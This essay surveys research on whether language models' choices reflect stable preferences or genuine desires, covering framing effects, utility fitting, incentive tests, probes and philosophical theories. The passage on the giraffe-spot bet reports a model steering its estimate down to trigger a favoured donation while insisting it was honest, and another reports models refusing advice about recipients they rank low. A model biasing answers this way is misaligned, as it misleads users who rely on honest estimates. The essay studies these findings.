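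The AI researcher Daniel Paleka distinguishes preferences that stay the same when the question is reworded from tendencies visible only on average. We can call the first strong and the second weak. In this example, Gemma 4 has a strong preference for the risky asset, at least across three wordings, while Llama has at most a weak preference either way.

Mazeika and colleagues fit utility functions to choices averaged over both orders of the options. Averaging is a sensible way to remove position bias, but we can't tell from the resulting number whether the model would make the same choice in each order. A large difference in utility probably represents a strong preference, while a small one may represent a tendency that swapping the order of the options would reverse.

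The same caution applies to the clear average tendencies Wang and colleagues found, because their experiment used one prompt wording and so can't show that the tendencies survive rewording. All 20 models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. This effect was large, with pooled odds of about six to one against such a question when its other features were held constant. The models also preferred shorter tasks more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors.

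Some evidence does connect models' choices across different formats. Wang and colleagues let models write about anything they liked, then had another model invent questions that would prompt similar writing. When they mixed 20 of these questions with the 180 from Quora, nearly every model preferred the invented ones to every other category. The models' free writing therefore predicted well which questions they would pick. But all the models were given the same invented questions, so the result is more about what models in general tend to write than about each model's own tastes.

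### Changing a preference on purpose

People may also change a model's preferences deliberately. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Federal Reserve researchers had models divide money between themselves and others. Most models favoured equal splits, but reframing the task or directly steering the models' internal states shifted their choices towards larger payoffs for themselves.

Buchanan and Foster gave Llama 3.1 8B further training to produce a particular attitude to risk. They then measured β on choices that had not appeared in the training, and got 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The model trained to be almost indifferent to risk also scored 0.99 for reflexivity and 0.95 for independence of irrelevant alternatives.

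So a language model can have a precise preference that is largely unaffected by the order of the options. But the training directly penalised position bias and sensitivity to a third option. The high scores therefore show that training can remove these faults in choices between assets, but not that the faults would also disappear from other choices.

A preference that training later changes can still have been stable, since people's tastes change too. Framing effects are a bigger problem for the claim that models have stable preferences, because the same model can give different answers when a question is reworded, without any training in between.

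### Agreement between models

If models' choices were only noise, different models would not produce similar rankings. Wang and colleagues measured similarity with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The models agreed more about broad types of task than about particular ones. The median correlation across pairs of models was 0.79 for rankings of the ten categories of question and 0.63 for individual questions. For work tasks, it was 0.53 across nine sectors of the economy and 0.46 for individual tasks.

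Models can share a preference but differ greatly in its strength. All 12 models in the study of financial assets disliked risk, but the highest estimate of β was nearly four times the lowest. How much models agree also depends on how much freedom they have. When Wang and colleagues asked models for an essay on any topic, 84 per cent of the 400 essays were contemplative. When the researchers gave models a computer with internet access and some free time, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

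Similar training data or methods could explain the agreement, so it doesn't mean that 20 models arrived at their preferences independently. The agreement also isn't evidence that any one model is coherent. Most models could agree about each pair of options, and the majority choices could still form a cycle, as with Nora's lunches.

### A fair comparison with people

A model may have some stable preferences even if many of its choices change with the wording, as people do. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students often asked a higher price for the bet they had not chosen, yet they presumably preferred more money to less. A person can give unstable answers about two gambles with similar average values and very stable answers about whether to win $4 or lose $1. Similarly, a model whose choices vary on a close trade-off may reliably reject an asset that is worse in every respect.

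We can't say from the existing percentages alone whether language models' preferences are more or less stable than people's. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found cyclic preferences in 14 to 19 per cent of the cases their method could settle, whereas the largest language models had cycles in under 1 per cent of triples. But the human experiments used lotteries of similar value, chosen because they might produce cycles, while the models compared a mixed set of options, including parrots and property rights for AIs. A mixed set contains many easy choices, which can be made consistently without finely ordered preferences.

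A fair comparison would give people and models the same options in the same wordings, and use choices that are about equally close for both. It would also have to test the same people with each wording, because repeated questions to a model all go to the same program. Many framing experiments instead give each wording to a different group, which measures the average shift but not how many individuals would change their answers.

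Memory also makes it hard to compare the consistency of people and models. A person who sees the same two options again may remember her earlier answer and repeat it to seem consistent, while a model in a fresh conversation has no memory of its earlier answer. Researchers could give people unrelated tasks and wait several days before repeating the question, or they could keep a model's earlier answers in the conversation. They would also have to decide how much time or reasoning to allow, because a model forced to answer with one token is closer to a person who has to answer instantly than to one who can think it over.

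Reasoning doesn't always make models' choices more consistent. It made the GPT-5.4 models more coherent on the ladders, and Wang and colleagues found less position bias on average in models that reason before answering. But when Buchanan and Foster told four smaller models to explain their reasoning first, position bias became stronger in all four, and in one it changed direction. The result of a comparison with people could therefore depend on which models the researchers chose and how they let the models answer.

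## Whether a language model's choices express desires

A model could answer every question consistently, however the questions were worded or ordered, and still not want anything. Nora's desire for tea affects more than her answer when someone asks which drink she prefers. It leads her to go to the shop without being asked, and to try another if the first is shut. Its effects also depend on her beliefs, so she stays at home if she thinks no shop has any tea. Researchers have begun to test whether the rankings they fit to language models' choices have similar effects. As before, a model's "preference" means only a pattern in its choices.

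### Offering models what they rank highly

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether a model does better work when success would bring about an outcome it ranks highly. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each model first chose between outcomes in four domains. Three concerned saving the lives of people of various religions, people of various countries, and animals of various species, and the fourth consisted of political policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility function for each model and domain, as Mazeika and colleagues had done, but held out 5 per cent of the pairs. The 28 rankings predicted the held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944 and a minimum of 0.889. Within any one group, the models almost always ranked saving more lives above saving fewer.

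The models then wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome went with which, and the majority chose the better entry.

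If the rankings worked as incentives, entries written for a high-ranked outcome should have won well over half of the comparisons that weren't ties. They won 51.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 48.7 to 53.6. Other changes to the prompt had much larger effects:

| First version of the prompt | Second version | First version won |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
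| Urges the model to try as hard as it can | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

These comparisons show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The models also had room to improve. In the test of effort, both versions of the prompt offered funding for a children's hospital, and the essays written with an appeal to try hard usually won. Essays written for high-ranked outcomes did no better than the hospital essays written without the appeal. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference either.

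The results for single models are less informative than the combined result. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie, which leaves about 138 for each model and task. After Zhou and Ackerman's correction for running 28 tests, a model would have needed to win roughly 63 per cent of those to count as showing an effect, so the tests could easily have missed a modest incentive effect in one model. Across all the models, though, the upper end of the confidence interval is an advantage of less than 4 percentage points, compared with 27 for the appeal to try hard.

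The one hint of an effect came in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps in utility, where the high-ranked side won 57.3 per cent. The excess came entirely from political policies, and the models seem to have done worse work for policies they ranked very low rather than better work for those they ranked high.

### Why a desire might not show in the work

Nobody gave people the same tasks with the same prizes, so it is hard to say how large an effect a real desire should have had. A writer who would much rather save sixty giraffes than one jellyfish might still write equally good essays for either, because she takes pride in her work or thinks she is unlikely to win, and the essays wouldn't show that she doesn't care about giraffes.

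The models may also not have believed the offer. Sponsors don't usually save a thousand lives because someone wrote a good essay, and a person who thought the promise was fake would have no reason to try harder. Two findings count against this explanation. Harmful outcomes did change the work when they appeared in the same kind of prompt, and two other language models that read the tested models' reasoning found acceptance of the story much more often than suspicion. The first finding is only partly convincing, because Zhou and Ackerman picked harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The models may have reacted to the topic whether or not they believed that anyone would pay for it.

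A third worry is that models may have little control over effort. A person can spend another hour on an essay, but a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token, so unless it reasons first, it can mainly change what it writes and how much. Asking the models to try hard made the reports on technical failures about 66 words longer on average and increased the share of rare words. That may be closer to following an instruction about style than to making an effort. Still, the models were able to write what the judges preferred, and doing so would have been the obvious way for a model to pursue the high-ranked outcome.

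Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the usual method of fitting utilities doesn't find desires that motivate models the way similar preferences motivate animals. That conclusion is reasonable for these rankings and this kind of work, but they did not test the most advanced models, and they allow that preferences might guide behaviour in other settings.

### Advice, refusals and persistence

Some preferences predict what models do. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, had five models rank 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, they asked the models which of two recipients a user should give to. The rankings implied by this advice were nearly the same as the models' own (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). When a user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the models gave more to those they ranked higher (correlations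 of 0.80 to 0.91). All five also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low.

The advice is weaker evidence of desire than these figures suggest, because "which do you prefer?" and "which should I give to?" are very similar questions. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have invited the models to give their own opinions. The refusals are more interesting, since nobody asked the models to treat recipients differently. But if developers trained the models to be wary of controversial organisations, that alone could explain both the low rankings and the refusals.

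Slama and colleagues then tested whether models were more accurate when their answers would benefit a recipient they preferred. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages, and each correct answer was supposed to help the user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they ranked the recipient higher, one tended to be less accurate, and two showed no relation. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred recipient to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred. On longer tasks, which involved searching the web or solving hacking puzzles, the recipient made no detectable difference, but these tests were too small to rule out a slight effect.

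Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may hide preferences that would otherwise matter, by making the models do a user's task well whoever benefits. Or the rankings may only reflect associations in the training data, with no goal behind them. To decide between them, Slama and colleagues suggest testing models that have had different amounts of helpfulness training. If the training hides preferences, models with less of it should show larger effects.

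Money transfers gave a different result. In an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) told models to send bitcoin to a recipient with a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often they tried before giving up. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all tended to try more times for recipients they said they liked more, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.62. Claude and Gemini tried the most times when they had chosen the recipient themselves.

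This looks more like effort than anything in the writing competitions does. But a model with doubts about a recipient may treat an error message as an excuse to stop. The researchers left out cases in which a model refused from the start, but that would not remove cases of milder reluctance.

Most of these results fit the idea that preferences influence which of several acceptable responses a model gives, more than how well it does a set task. A model has to choose which recipient to recommend, and whether to try again or stop after each error. Betley and colleagues also asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. Four models tended to pick activities they had rated highly in other conversations, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.82. When the models could use a coin-flipping tool, the correlation almost disappeared.

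A language model's choices in one setting don't always predict its choices in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers to questions and used them to predict what the same models would do in the last round of several games, when there was nothing left to plan for. The predictions differed from actual play most consistently on how much money the model itself received.

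### Combining preferences with beliefs

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues comes close to testing whether models' preferences combine with beliefs as desires do. A user asks a model for the most accurate estimate of the number of black spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet, an estimate above a certain threshold will lead to a donation to a good cause, and any other estimate will lead to a donation to a bad one. A second version swaps the two causes.

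Most of the models gave different estimates when the prompt changed what a high number would bring about, although they weren't asked to help the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 could trigger the good donation only with an estimate below 40 million. It first arrived at 54 million, then repeatedly lowered its assumed number of spots per giraffe until the estimate fell to 36 million, while insisting that its answer was honest. The bias changes direction with the consequences of a high number, as a desire for the good donation would be expected to make it do when combined with a belief about which estimates trigger that donation.

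But the prompt stated which estimates would help, so the models did not have to use their own knowledge. It is also unclear whether the models were serving their own aim. In one run, Qwen3.6 reasoned that the user wanted the good cause to get the money. A wish to please the user might therefore explain the bias just as well as a preference for good causes.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, separate the two ingredients by asking a model for its probabilities as well as its choices. Suppose a model recommends treating a patient whenever it puts the chance of an illness at 20 per cent or more. At exactly 20 per cent, treating and not treating should have the same expected cost:

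0.2 × (cost of missing the illness) = 0.8 × (cost of needless treatment)

The model therefore chooses as if missing the illness were four times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The equation alone doesn't show that anything in the model weighs these errors against each other, any more than a representation theorem shows this about a person. Better evidence would be a recommendation that changed whenever new test results moved the model's stated probability across 20 per cent.

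### Interpreting the whole system

Whether a language model's choices express desires depends partly on what desires are. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) considers two traditions. The first is *interpretationism*, Davidson and Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour.

Language models that write software are the most promising candidates for having desires. A model that can edit and run code may split a job into parts, write and test them, and change its plan when a test fails. It is natural to say that it wants the software to work and believes that a certain line contains a mistake. Goldstein and Levinstein mention several reasons for caution. The user sets the goal, and each session typically starts with no memory of earlier ones. The philosopher Raphaël Millière also argues that current training produces only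 shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt. The point about the user seems the weakest, because an employee who fixes a program at her manager's request may still want it to work.

They consider instability potentially the most serious problem. If a small change in wording makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They suggest two possible replies. Each conversation might contain a different agent with its own goals, or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the variation. The second reply would explain why models write equally good essays whatever the prize. But a goal as vague as pleasing the user could explain almost any response, so it needs independent evidence.

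On this view, the same model may have some desires and lack others. Saying that it wants to fix the program helps to predict a long series of steps. Saying that it wants to save giraffes, based on a fitted ranking, would have led someone to wrongly predict better essays in Zhou and Ackerman's competitions. Goldstein and Levinstein think the evidence about action leaves the general question open. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue more directly that language models have beliefs and desires, because they can answer questions and make suggestions.

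### States inside the network

The second tradition is *representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended. On this view, a desire is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on other states and on behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein think such states will be easier to identify in language models, because researchers can inspect everything inside them. They describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A simple program could read from the model's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. This is evidence that the model has something like a belief about the board, but a model can represent a board without wanting to win.

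In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for the other half. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts the utility from the model's internal numbers. If **h** is the list of numbers that the model computes while reading a task, the probe finds a list of weights **w** and a constant *b* such that

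utility ≈ **w** · **h** + *b*

The product **w** · **h** multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results.

A probe that predicts a model's choices might show only that the model recognises types of task. If the model prefers mathematics, for example, a probe that detects mathematics will predict its choices. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* tries to distinguish a description of a task from an evaluation of it by changing the context so that the model prefers different tasks. A probe that detects mathematics should then fail to predict the model's choices, while one that detects the model's evaluation should change its predictions to match. When the researchers gave the model an evil character to play, the probe's response to tasks reversed.

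They also tested whether the evaluation affects choices by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of **w** to **h** while the model runs. This raises the utility the probe would predict. If the model then chooses the task more often, the evaluation helps cause the choice rather than only reflecting it. The researchers conclude that the model represents how good a task is by the model's own standards.

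This is better evidence for a conative state than a fitted ranking alone, because it concerns a cause of the choices, but it is still only about choosing. To test for an effect on effort, one could repeat the writing competition and steer along **w** while the model reads about the prize. If the model's writing improved without any instruction to try harder, the same internal state would be producing both choice and effort, which is much closer to what Nora's desire does.

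### Learning from reward, and feeling

Some theories of desire require more than the right behaviour and internal causes. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that wanting something is having representations of it that drive reward-based learning. Language models learn from reward during training, when people or other models rate their replies and a program adjusts the network. But developers usually stop adjusting the network before the public uses it. A model can still learn from examples within a conversation, but nobody has shown that this learning depends on a reward signal of the kind the theory requires. So on this theory, a model in ordinary use probably has no desires, however it behaves. It is less clear whether a model has desires on Pober's version, because a trained network might contain expectations of reward. To support that possibility, researchers would have to show that a direction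 like **w** tracks the reward the model came to expect in training, and not just what it chooses.

On Millikan and Papineau's theory, a desire is a state with the biological function of producing action. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can give a model's internal states functions, as natural selection does in living things. If so, a state that training favoured because it led to helpful replies might count as a desire to help. A model's ranking of countries by whose citizens it would save first looks more like a by-product of training, so it probably would not count as a desire.

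If desire requires pleasure, the experiments provide very little evidence about whether models have desires. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that models may lack the feelings that normally go with preferences, since the preferences don't motivate them. This inference is weak, because rats without dopamine seem to enjoy sugar that they make no effort to get, and Strawson's imaginary Weather Watchers would care about the weather without doing anything. Strong motivation wouldn't show that a model feels anything either, because "wanting" in Berridge's sense need not be conscious.

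### Who or what has the preference

Even if there are desires somewhere in a language model, it isn't obvious what has them. One candidate is the trained network, a fixed set of numbers that a company may use in thousands of conversations at once. Another is the character the network presents, usually a helpful assistant, and a third is the individual conversation.

The probe experiment casts doubt on the idea that the network itself has preferences, because the same network evaluated tasks differently when it played an evil character. If the network had preferences of its own, at least one of the two characters would be an act. It seems simpler to say that the network contains a mechanism for evaluating tasks, which different characters use in different ways. But Slama and colleagues cite work by Lee and colleagues in which models' values changed little across a wide range of assigned characters.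 The ordinary assistant character may be hard to displace, so that most prompts change its manner but not its preferences.

Goldstein and Levinstein's first reply to the problem of instability suggests treating each conversation as a separate agent. In their example, a model writes poetry in one conversation and plays chess in another, and the chess player wants to win but has no interest in poetry. If each conversation is a separate agent, a utility function fitted to thousands of fresh conversations is more like an opinion poll than a record of one mind. Each agent compares only the options in its own prompt, and none ranks 150 outcomes. The overall ranking could still be consistent because all the conversations run on the same network, much as identical twins may have similar tastes without sharing a single desire.

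Zhou and Ackerman measured a model's ranking in some conversations and its work in others. That is a fair test if the preference belongs to the network or to a character that appears in all of them. If it belongs to a single conversation, they should have measured both in the same one. But Slama and colleagues warn that a model that has just stated a preference may act in line with it only because the statement is still in its context. Researchers could avoid this by copying a conversation partway through, then asking the model for its ranking in one copy and giving it the task in the other.
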